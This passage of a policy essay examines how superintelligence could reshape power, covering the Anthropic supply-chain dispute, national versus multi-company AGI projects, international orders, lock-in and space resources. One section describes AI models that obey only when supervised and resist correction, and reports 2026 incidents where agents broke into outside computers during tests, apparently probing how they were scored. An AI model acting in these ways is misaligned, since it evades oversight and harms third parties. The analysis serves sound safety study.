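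The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its models after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court still thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, which would be true of almost any AI company.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government replied that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court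 would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided, and the second ban remained in force.

So far the government has shown that it can punish an AI company, but not that it can command one. Anthropic kept its terms and lost the department's business. A company with many other customers can survive that loss, though a smaller supplier might have given in.

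The department's complaint is reasonable, because an elected government has a better claim than a company's managers to decide how to fight a war, and commanders need to know what their equipment will do. A model that refuses illegal orders might also refuse a lawful one by mistake during an operation. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the ruling may let the government act against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The department might then treat a safeguard against coups as a supply chain risk. Congress could avoid this by writing the limits into law, so that they apply to every supplier and don't depend on a company's terms.

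### One national project or several companies?

The Manhattan-style project that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024 could put most of this power in one place. Its supporters have good arguments. One project could be much more secure than today's companies and combine their chips and researchers. It would end the race between American companies, which might leave more time for safety. An elected government would be in charge instead of unelected executives. If the United States and China ever agreed to slow down, inspectors would have fewer places to watch.

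If five companies each had an independent 10 per cent chance a year of losing their best model to spies, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 41 per cent. A single project would be safer even if extra spying raised its annual risk to 20 per cent.

Someone who took control of one of five equal companies would still face four others with AI just as good, a check that would be missing if there were only one project. Separate companies provide this check only while they stay roughly equal. If one pulls far ahead, its leaders could have the same exclusive access as the leaders of a national project, with less public oversight.

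Speed adds to the pressure to centralise. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the Cuban missile crisis happening ten times faster. It would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Davidson told Gultasli that in a world like that, it would be tempting to give one trusted leader the power to act quickly, which he calls extremely dangerous. He would prefer democratic institutions to use AI to speed up their work, for example by letting AI systems look for a deal between two governments and leaving the final decision to human leaders.

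A national project could also frighten other countries. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals would have reason to attack a state about to gain a decisive advantage, and their argument is especially strong for an openly declared government programme. A private company also worries rivals, but its intentions are more ambiguous because it has customers and commercial motives.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Davidson, Hadshar and William MacAskill found it very unclear whether centralising AGI development would be good or bad, but leaned against it because it would concentrate power. Their leaning seems right for the United States at present, partly because the government could get much of the security benefit without owning the project. It could require companies to meet military standards for protecting their models, and help them catch spies. Ending the race between companies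 is harder without merging them, though the law could limit how fast they all develop AI.

If a government did centralise AI development, who held power would depend largely on who could change the model. The government could require several bodies, including Congress and an independent inspector, to approve changes, much as two officers must act together to launch some nuclear missiles. A president who wanted to act quickly might try to get around this requirement.

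### What if the system obeys nobody?

All these plans and fears assume that someone can control the system. If nobody can, a superintelligence is not an instrument of national power, even if a national laboratory built it.

People could lose control of an AI that had no hatred of them. Engineers train a model by rewarding some behaviour rather than writing its aims directly, and a model that always follows instructions may get the same score as one that follows them only when it detects supervision. The difference might not appear until the model had a real chance to act without supervision. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so a system with slightly wrong aims could have reason to resist correction.

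This argument shows how control could fail, but not how likely that is. Current models usually do what their users ask. Developers can use one model to monitor another, and can study a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Nobody knows whether these methods would work on a system far cleverer than its makers.

Partial failures are also possible. A leader might keep the formal power to decide but follow the AI's advice every time, because it was usually right and there was no time to check. A foreign enemy might also turn the system against its owner. Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate today's leading AI systems with clever inputs.

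A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup would increase the danger of a misaligned AI taking power for itself, because the plotter has to trust AI to seize power for him and can't easily use people to watch it while it does so. The commenter adds that if the AI did hand power to the plotter, this would be evidence that alignment was working. The same coup attempt could therefore lead to either dictatorship or loss of control over the AI.

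In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which AI agents exceeded their authority, including by breaking into outside organisations' computers during tests. In the largest case, the victim announced the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. These incidents show that leading companies can't yet reliably keep capable agents within the limits they set, and don't always notice immediately when agents cross them.

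These incidents are much weaker evidence that AI will try to take over. METR, which investigated the largest attack, judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. The companies stopped the agents, and some of the failures came from badly configured tests, which people can fix. But an agent under military command could be dangerous without seeking power. If it broke into an extra network during an operation against a nuclear-armed rival, the rival might think someone had ordered the break-in.

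## What political orders could follow on Earth?

Suppose people do manage to control superintelligence. The countries that had it would still need some way of dealing with each other and with everyone else. Most proposals and scenarios fit one of five patterns:

| Order | Who decides | What holds it together | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant state | Its government | Force that nobody can match | Tyranny, or a war to stop its rise |
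| Two blocs | The leading power in each | Fear of retaliation | One bloc pulls ahead, or a crisis escalates |
| Many powers in balance | Nobody | Deterrence and shifting alliances | More quarrels, and more hands on dangerous technology |
| Shared international project | Member governments, by vote | Joint control of chips and models | A member seizes it or builds its own in secret |
| Agreed halt | The states that police it | Inspections, and fear of losing control | Cheating, or AI that becomes too cheap to police |

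RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) divides the possibilities more finely, into eight scenarios from a longer report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues. Two of them, "Cold War 2" and "The New '90s", are named after orders that many people still remember.

### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's coalition of democracies would control the supply of chips and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner as proposing that the United States wait until it is clearly going to win and then offer China a deal. China would accept limits on its AI, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and not interfere in Chinese affairs.

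This offer faces the commitment problem, because the United States would be making its promise just when it no longer needed China's agreement. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan assumes that China wouldn't attack first and that Washington would use its lead to make AI safe. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for AI safety.

The physicist Max Tegmark replied to Amodei in an October 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars*, arguing that nobody could win such a race because whoever built superintelligence first would lose control of it. He wanted the American and Chinese governments, each acting out of self-interest, to impose safety standards on their own companies and to develop "tool AI" that people can control.

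Which country wins matters only if Tegmark is wrong about control, and in that case his main objection fails, though the danger of war remains. His alternative works only if both governments share his pessimism about control.

### Two blocs, or many powers

AI is already mostly a contest between two countries. According to CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance (a measure of AI computing power) in May 2025, and China had 15 per cent. The United States produced 40 notable models in 2024, China 15 and Europe three.

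*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that even if only one country had AGI, it would not automatically dominate, because it would still have to find uses for AGI that were worth the cost. The report advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. If both countries succeeded at this, neither would stay ahead for long and the world would keep two leading powers. CNAS also wants the United States to limit the spread of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offer other countries alternatives, so much of the rivalry would be over whose systems those countries used.

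With many powers, the others could combine against any state that tried to dominate. But there would also be more relationships to manage, with 45 among ten powers compared with one between two. Rendall and colleagues also mention the "unilateralist's curse", meaning that when many actors can each do something dangerous, the least cautious one determines the outcome. A 2020 survey they cite found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

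### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) look for a way to keep the balance between the two powers without a race. They think disarmament would fail because a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medicines and wealth it could bring, whereas a country that gives up missiles can spend the money on housing or health care.

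Goldstein and Salib would merge a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so sharing one would let the country that was behind catch up immediately. A promise to share wouldn't be enough, since either government could keep a better model secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the joint laboratory to have the best researchers and the most chips in the world. It would train one base model, then adapt it into American and Chinese versions.

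The two countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally, because a country that could run 10,000 times fewer copies would gain little from having the same model. The United States would find this very hard to accept. To equalise the two shares, it would have to give China 40 per cent of its computing power on CFR's figures, or 47 per cent on the 16-to-1 estimate from 80,000 Hours. China could instead catch up by building more, but American export controls are meant to prevent that.

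Each government could also take the shared model home and improve it in secret. If AI research was moving quickly, even a small secret project might get well ahead of the joint one. The two countries would need to inspect each other's data centres, which is also the hardest part of agreeing to a halt.

### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill's model for a shared AGI project is Intelsat, which a group of governments founded in 1964 to own and run communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model for AGI than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because most uses of AGI will probably be commercial. The United States initially owned about 61 per cent of Intelsat, and a later agreement capped each member's share of the vote at 40 per cent.

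Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out MacAskill's design in detail. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop training frontier models outside the project, and the project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. China could join later, but MacAskill assumes Washington wouldn't accept it as a founder.

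The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what aims to give the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

The first of those requirements may be weaker than it looks. Companies and other countries could buy 23 per cent of the shares, but only countries could vote. If companies bought all 23 per cent, and votes were divided in proportion to the remaining shares, the United States would hold 52 of the other 77 per cent, which is 67.5 per cent of the votes. It would then have a two-thirds majority by itself, and the only formal check would be the need for five other founders to agree.

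MacAskill also proposes physical checks. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would take six founders. This would protect stored copies better than working ones, since a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it. If the American government seized the data centres on its territory, it might find a usable copy.

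Washington might accept these limits to secure its chip supply and share the cost. MacAskill says that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Other countries could also threaten to withhold the machines that make chips. MacAskill thinks such a project is probably feasible and desirable, but worries that it would be bureaucratic and that including more countries would give spies more opportunities. The Chinese government might see a project with these nine founders as much like Amodei's coalition.

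### An agreement to stop

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, which could take decades. The draft treaty, written at MIRI, would start with an executive council of the United States and China, and would let people keep using today's AI.

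The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep together more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at half capacity, they would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

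But the same amount of computing power produces a better model every year. If algorithms kept getting three times as efficient annually, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would, after four years, produce as good a model as a run 81 times larger does today. The draft therefore restricts research on algorithms too. That research would be much harder to police than chips, because a few people can do it without a data centre. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If they are right, a halt could only delay superintelligence.

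Nearly every country would have to join the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. They estimate that if only the United States paused, Chinese companies could catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They accept that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist.

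Rival countries might cooperate to restrain AI if their leaders became frightened enough for themselves. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. Root (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from game theory in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In Root's model, growing shared risks could give rivals reason to cooperate to stop the spread of AGI.

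### Countries without frontier AI

Most countries would have little say in any of these arrangements. According to CFR's figures, the United States and China had about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power in May 2025, and all other countries shared the remaining 10 per cent or so. A government that relies on foreign models and chips has to worry that the supplier will raise prices, cut off access or learn its secrets. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns that such countries risk a strategic disadvantage.

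Amadori and colleagues' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that countries that are not superpowers would lose bargaining power if a superpower's companies automated large parts of their economies. The paper calls one response the "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies itself with a superpower and hopes it wins. For this to work, the superpower would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a major war. Even then, the ally would have no defence if the winner decided to ignore its sovereignty.

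Chatham House, a British think tank, gives a more encouraging example. The United Arab Emirates gave up the goal of technological independence in return for access to American AI and huge investments in data centres. It had money and energy to offer, and Chatham House considers it "a valued partner, not a vassal state". That description is fair now, but a country with superintelligence might soon have plenty of money and energy of its own.

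Other countries avoid choosing a side. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, align with a great power on some issues only, and help rivals agree on common rules. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) recommends that countries with different strengths form small partnerships instead of each trying to become independent in AI. These strategies work best when several powers compete for partners. If one state dominated, it would have less reason to offer other countries good terms.

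The countries with the most leverage, such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, make chips or the machines that produce them. They could delay a superpower's AI programme by refusing to supply it, but the superpowers could probably find other suppliers or make their own within several years. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* argues that America's allies should bargain now, while America still needs their help against China. Eva B, a member of Amadori's group, instead proposes that middle powers sign a binding treaty to prevent superintelligence, without waiting for the superpowers to join.

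Under MacAskill's plan, non-member countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to the AI, a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a portion of a 10 per cent block of shares. Half of that block would be divided equally among all countries and half by population. India, with about 18 per cent of the world's people, would get a little over 0.9 per cent of the shares. Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the board, so even India would have to invest to get a seat.

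### Would a single authority make the world safer?

Bostrom thinks a singleton could solve problems that separate states can't. It could forbid arms races and wars, and enforce rules on dangerous technologies everywhere. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he argued that if some invention let small groups cause mass destruction, civilisation might need extremely effective policing and global governance to survive.

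The present system also carries a long-term risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues think nuclear deterrence is statistically almost certain to fail in the long run. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 63 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it is still nearly 10 per cent. A single authority might remove that danger, but a struggle to create one could itself cause a nuclear war.

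Maurizio Tinnirello, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, applied offensive realism to AI. This theory holds that states seek dominance because no higher authority protects them. Under that theory, insecurity would push states to compete for control of the world. A singleton might end this insecurity, but the state that created it would have done so for its own safety and might care little about the safety of others.

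Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh write that a superintelligence would have "the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Deudney argued in his 2007 book *Bounding Power* that people need protection both from anarchy and from rulers with too much power. He admired the early United States, whose states formed a union but kept their own militias.

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that whoever controlled a superintelligence could defeat any opposition, so even one built by a democracy would probably lead to a global dictatorship. Courts and elections matter only if someone can enforce their results. When people inside a country can't stop their rulers, outsiders sometimes can, as when foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany and Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia. Under a global dictatorship, there would be no foreign army to intervene.

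Self-interest might lead such a ruler to treat people decently. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* examines a related case, in which the ruler is a misaligned AI. People can flee the worst of several competing AIs, and even a single AI has a reason not to ruin people whose output it wants to keep taking. The same reasoning could apply to a human dictator, but the incentive weakens as machines do more of the work. If people produced only 1 per cent of the world's output, doubling their output would make the dictator's tax base only 1 per cent larger.

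Supporters of a single authority can answer that it need not have a single ruler. MacAskill's project, for example, would divide control among the founders. That is clearly better than giving one government everything, but the checks would work only while each founder could stop the others from using the AI. Nobody has tried to maintain such a balance over a technology that could help one founder break it. The danger of a bad single authority therefore seems a stronger reason for caution than the hope of a good one is a reason to build it.

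### How long could one regime last?

No regime so far has been permanent, because founders die, their successors want different things, officials ignore orders, people rebel and foreign armies invade. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could remove most of these causes of change and so allow lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to change for a very long time. They think an institution run by AI could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

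The first step is to preserve the founders' aims. People misremember and reinterpret them, but computers can compare copies of a file and repair any that are damaged. If an institution keeps ten copies, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of damage in a year, and repairs the damaged ones every year, it loses the file only if all ten fail in the same year, a chance of 1 in 10²⁰.

The institution could then have AI systems carry out those aims. Unlike officials, they wouldn't age or need successors with new ideas, and the institution could test them and replace any that began to behave differently. It could also preserve AI systems that understood the founders well enough to judge new situations as they would have. If the institution was powerful enough to prevent rebellion and had no foreign rivals, little could force it to change. The argument applies both to a dictator and to an institution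 that most of the world's powers had created together.

Preserving a file is much easier than keeping a government in power. If a regime has a constant annual chance *h* of falling, its chance of lasting *T* years is about

$$e^{-hT}$$

A regime with a 1 per cent annual risk of falling has an even chance of surviving for about 69 years. For an even chance of surviving a million years, its annual risk would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million. If a regime claimed its risk was that low, nobody could check the claim against experience.

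The regime's AI systems might also share a hidden flaw. Keeping several copies of an AI helps protect against random damage, but if the original misunderstands its instructions, every copy will too. Rendall and colleagues note that even an aligned AI might not stay aligned. Something unforeseen, such as a natural disaster or a new technology, could also bring the regime down.

These objections make a regime lasting trillions of years look very speculative, but they offer much less reassurance about the next few centuries. A regime with a 0.1 per cent risk of falling each year would have an even chance of lasting almost 700 years, long enough to shape the lives of many generations. Its founders might choose to allow change, but a government that feared losing power would have strong reason not to.

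MacAskill tries to keep his project from settling too much too soon by making his draft treaty temporary. The members would have to agree on a permanent treaty within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then, though, the United States might be so much stronger than the other founders that they would have little to bargain with.

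## How much lies beyond Earth, and could one power take it?

Some writers on superintelligence discuss how rival powers might divide the solar system, or even the galaxy. Almost all the matter and energy that people could ever use lies beyond Earth, and machines that build copies of themselves might be able to reach it. A country that took most of it could become far richer than all the others combined without conquering any of them.

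### How much is there?

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area $4\pi d^2$, where d is Earth's distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. Earth blocks a disc of area $\pi R^2$, where R is Earth's radius, about 6,370 kilometres. The share of the Sun's output that Earth catches is therefore

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{R^2}{4d^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

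or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two billionths, which is about four times too high.)

People now use about 20 trillion watts of power. The sunlight that falls on Earth carries more than 8,000 times as much, and the Sun's total output is about 19 trillion times what people use.

Heat would limit growth on Earth well before people ran out of ways to generate power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would warm the planet by about 25°C. That much power is about 12 doublings from today's energy use, so an economy whose energy use doubled every year would reach it in about 12 years. It would then have a strong reason to move its heavy industry into space.

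The Milky Way contains about 250 billion stars, according to *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). Beyond the Milky Way, the expansion of space limits how far anyone can go. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a signal sent from Earth today can never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, less than 5 per cent of those we can see. A spacecraft travelling at a constant half the speed of light could go only half as far, and so could reach only an eighth as many galaxies.

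| Region | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Earth | 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output |
| Solar system | The whole output of one star |
| Milky Way | About 250 billion stars |
| Reachable universe | About 20 billion galaxies |

These limits depend on the expansion of space continuing to accelerate, as it does in the standard model of cosmology. Ord warns that this isn't settled, and that a different model could change the limits completely.

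There is little physical reason to hurry. By Ord's figures, waiting a million years would put about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and waiting 100 million years about 2 per cent. He thinks a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by one part in five billion. The main reason to rush would be fear that someone else might get there first.

Distant galaxies also couldn't help a country win a contest on Earth. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away, so a government that sent machines there would wait at least five million years for anything to come back. Even the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away. Only the solar system matters for national power, though the rest matters to people who care about what happens in the very distant future and about whose values shape it.

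### Could machines reach it?

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know how easily an alien civilisation could have spread to our galaxy, so they worked out how humans might spread to others. They weren't trying to predict what governments will do. They call their method exploratory engineering, which means looking for designs that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build.

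Their plan begins with robots taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The robots start with one square kilometre of solar panels, which power machines that dig up the planet and launch the material into space. Factories there turn it into more collectors, which beam power back to the mines.

The growth comes from each collector powering the construction of many more. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre receives about nine billion watts of sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of this becomes usable power and that a tenth of that power goes into lifting material off the planet, which takes about nine million joules per kilogram. In five years, one square kilometre of collectors would lift about five million tonnes. If half of that material is suitable for building collectors, it would make nearly 700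 square kilometres of new ones.

Six such multiplications would be enough to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg allow another five years to process each load, and calculate that the robots would use up Mercury in about 31 years, most of it in the last four. If each multiplication were only tenfold, the robots would need 17 instead of six, and the project might take three times as long. The plan therefore doesn't depend much on how efficient the machines are, provided they can build more of themselves without human workers.

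The swarm would then power giant magnetic guns or lasers that launch probes at other galaxies. Each probe would carry a rocket to slow it down on arrival and a replicator, a small machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and starts building an industry there. The table shows how long the Sun would take to supply the energy to launch probes to every galaxy within range.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within range | Time with a 30-gram replicator | Time with a 500-tonne replicator |
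|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 940 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,400 years |

These times depend on the assumptions that the swarm captures nearly all the Sun's light and that about a sixth of its energy ends up in the probes. Even the fastest probes reach only about a fifth as many galaxies as Ord counts, partly because the expansion of space gradually slows them as they coast and partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies.

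### Which steps are speculative?

Nobody has carried out any of these steps on anything like the necessary scale, but some are much closer to existing technology than others.

| Step | What the plan needs | Present technology |
|---|---|---|
| Mining Mercury | Robots that mine, build factories and make more robots without people | NASA had a design for a self-copying lunar factory in 1980, but nobody has built one |
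| Collecting sunlight | Thin mirrors, engines and solar cells in vast numbers | The parts are familiar, but nobody has made or steered anything like so many |
| Launching probes | Guns or lasers that reach at least half the speed of light | The fastest spacecraft so far has reached about 0.06 per cent of it |
| Crossing space | Machines that still work after millions or billions of years | Nobody can test this |
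| Slowing down | An almost perfect fission rocket, or a fusion or antimatter one | No such rocket exists |
| Starting again | A 30-gram machine that can build an industry from an asteroid | Only living things do anything similar |

The 30-gram replicator is perhaps the boldest assumption. Armstrong and Sandberg point to acorns, which can weigh as little as about a gram and still grow into a large structure that makes more acorns, but an oak needs soil, water and air. Their upper limit of 500 tonnes comes from a cautious 1980 design for a probe that would take 500 years to copy itself. With a replicator that heavy, the launches would need centuries or millennia of the Sun's output instead of hours. That is still very short for a civilisation that lasts millions of years, but much too long for a government to treat as a side project.

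Slowing down is the step that Armstrong and Sandberg themselves consider weakest, along with their estimate of how much dust lies between galaxies. To stop from a speed v, a rocket whose exhaust leaves at a fraction u of the speed of light c must start with a mass $m_0$ that is a multiple of its final mass $m_1$:

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = e^{\operatorname{artanh}(v/c)/u}$$

The exhaust speed of the paper's fission rocket is about 4 per cent of light speed, so stopping a 30-gram payload from half the speed of light takes a rocket of about 31 tonnes. If the engine turned only half as much of its fuel into energy, the exhaust speed would fall to 2.8 per cent of light speed and the rocket would have to weigh about 9,500 tonnes. Dust matters too, because at 99 per cent of light speed a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. If there were ten times as much dust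 as estimated in the paper, even getting beyond our small local group of galaxies would be difficult.

A superintelligence might design better rockets and shields, but it couldn't change the equation or remove the dust. Using the solar system's resources is much easier, since mining and collecting sunlight require only the first two steps in the table, which are also the steps that bear on the balance of power between countries.

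### Does taking new resources create a lead or preserve one?

In an essay for Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the world, Tom Davidson makes a separate case about unclaimed resources, which he calls the Grabbing New Resources Argument. If a country could harness all the Sun's energy, its output might rise about a billionfold, provided it didn't run out of raw materials. A country with a temporary lead in technology, wealth or arms might therefore take the solar system and end up with more than 99.9 per cent of all resources.

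But a country with 60 per cent of the world's output might get only 60 per cent of the new resources. Other countries would have rockets too, and good reason to stop it from taking everything. In that case everyone would get much richer, but the shares wouldn't change.

Davidson points out that taking resources in proportion to output could still make a temporary lead permanent. If two powers have equal resources on Earth, but one has technology that makes it nine times as productive, that power produces 90 per cent of their combined output. Eventually technology reaches its limits, the other power catches up, and each produces half. But if they divide the solar system while the leader is still ahead, the leader gets 90 per cent of it, and the follower will have only a ninth as many resources as the leader even after its technology catches up.

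| What happens in space | Leader's share while it is ahead | Leader's share after the follower catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes there | 90% | 50% |
| They take it in proportion to output | 90% | 90% |
| The leader takes nearly everything | Rises towards 100% | Nearly 100% |

A proportional division would preserve a lead for as long as the owners could hold what they had taken. A modest lead would turn into domination only if the contest were winner-takes-all, or nearly so. Davidson thinks such a contest is plausible but doesn't try to settle whether it would happen.

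Self-copying industry could produce one, at least in part. On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, the area of collectors grows from one square kilometre to about 42 million billion square kilometres in 31 years. That is an average of about 3.4 times a year. Suppose two countries use identical robots to mine Mercury, but one starts earlier. When the planet runs out, the country that started first would have roughly these shares of the collectors:

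| Head start | Leader's share |
|---|---|
| Seven months | 67% |
| One year | 77% |
| Five years | 99.8% |

A lead as short as the present American lead in AI models could thus turn an equal contest into a two-to-one division. But the follower wouldn't have to accept this, because it could mine the Moon or the asteroids instead. The whole swarm needs less than 0.1 per cent of the planets' mass, so the two powers would run out of sunlight to capture before they ran out of materials.

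A swarm closer to the Sun also intercepts sunlight before it reaches anything farther out. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would leave Earth in the dark, so other countries would see it as a threat to their survival. The builder could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost none of the sunlight, but everyone on Earth would then depend on the builder to keep the gap open.

Space might also come too late to decide which power dominates. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thought that whoever starts a Dyson swarm first would have a good chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, unless AGI had already given someone one. Another replied that it was unclear what in space would cause this, beyond the ordinary effect of faster growth, and that Earth has so much room for growth that somebody might gain a decisive advantage without leaving it. The heat limit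 supports this. Energy use could grow about 4,000-fold before the planet warmed by 25°C, and a country that grew even a hundredfold while its rivals stood still would dominate the world economy.

### Would arriving first bring exclusive control?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares the solar system to Siberia. Russia grew from a modest state in the mid-1500s to an empire about 50 times as large by 1900, partly because it had better weapons, and it is still powerful today largely because of that land. This history is good evidence that a country can keep territory after losing the advantage that won it. But the peoples Russia defeated as it expanded east had far fewer weapons, while a country expanding into space would have to worry about rivals with nuclear missiles.

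The first country to build a large industry in space would have a military advantage over rivals still launching from Earth. Lifting a kilogram free of Earth's gravity takes about 63 million joules, seven times as much as on Mercury, and every rocket from Earth has to climb slowly past any weapons already in orbit. The orbiting interceptors that Govind Pimpale proposes against nuclear missiles could probably also shoot down a rival's space rockets. A country with these interceptors might be able to keep everyone else out of space.

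Rivals could interfere too, especially at the start. Launch sites are few and easy to find, and the United States, Russia, China and India have each shown that they can destroy a satellite. But rivals would need to act before the swarm of collectors around Mercury looked impressive. After two of the six multiplications, the collectors would produce about 70 times as much power as humanity uses now, while covering only about a hundred-billionth of their final area.

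Weapons on Earth would still matter after that. Unless the leading country moved its people into space, a rival's missiles could reach them. The rival could threaten an attack if the leader tried to shut it out, although it might struggle to convince anyone that it would start a nuclear war over Mercury. An industry thousands of times larger than Earth's might also build a missile shield that today's economies can't afford.

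Control of other stars would depend more on speed. Since nothing travels faster than light, nobody could catch a probe already moving at nearly that speed until it had gone a very long way. Launching first with a slower probe gives much less of an advantage. If one country launched at half the speed of light and a rival launched 20 years later at 80 per cent, the rival would arrive first at every star more than about 27 light years away. A country that rushed to launch slow probes could therefore claim a few nearby stars but lose the rest of the galaxy to a rival.

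A power that reached a star system first would still have to keep it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that whoever settles a system could probably defend it. An attacker would have to cross an enormous distance for little benefit, and the defender could surround the system with dust, which would destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light. If so, the first division of the stars might last indefinitely. The paper also says that nobody has studied the question thoroughly and that popular accounts of war in space usually favour the attacker. Planets follow predictable paths, for example, so an attacker could aim fast projectiles at them from far away. A newly landed 30-gram replicator would also have no dust cloud to protect it, and a second probe that arrived soon afterwards might compete with it on equal terms.

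Even a secure settlement might not stay under its founder's control. A government on Earth could not supervise machines if its orders took years, or thousands of years, to reach them. It would have to give the machines the right aims before they left and rely on those aims not changing. Armstrong and Sandberg think their plan to send probes directly to distant galaxies would help, because it needs only two or three generations of copies, which leaves less time for aims to drift.

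Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* argues that if defence is easier than attack in space, each star could govern itself without much fear of its neighbours. But it warns that letting people keep whatever they can grab and defend would encourage a race to grab it. Armstrong and Sandberg describe the same logic among alien civilisations, which might all be happy to leave the universe empty but seize it anyway because each fears that another will.

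### What does space law allow?

The main law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds the United States, China, Russia and more than 100 other countries. Article I says everyone is free to explore and use space. Article II says space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, is "not subject to national appropriation" through claims of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. The treaty also makes each government responsible for what its companies do in space, so a state can't easily avoid Article II by letting a company make the claim.

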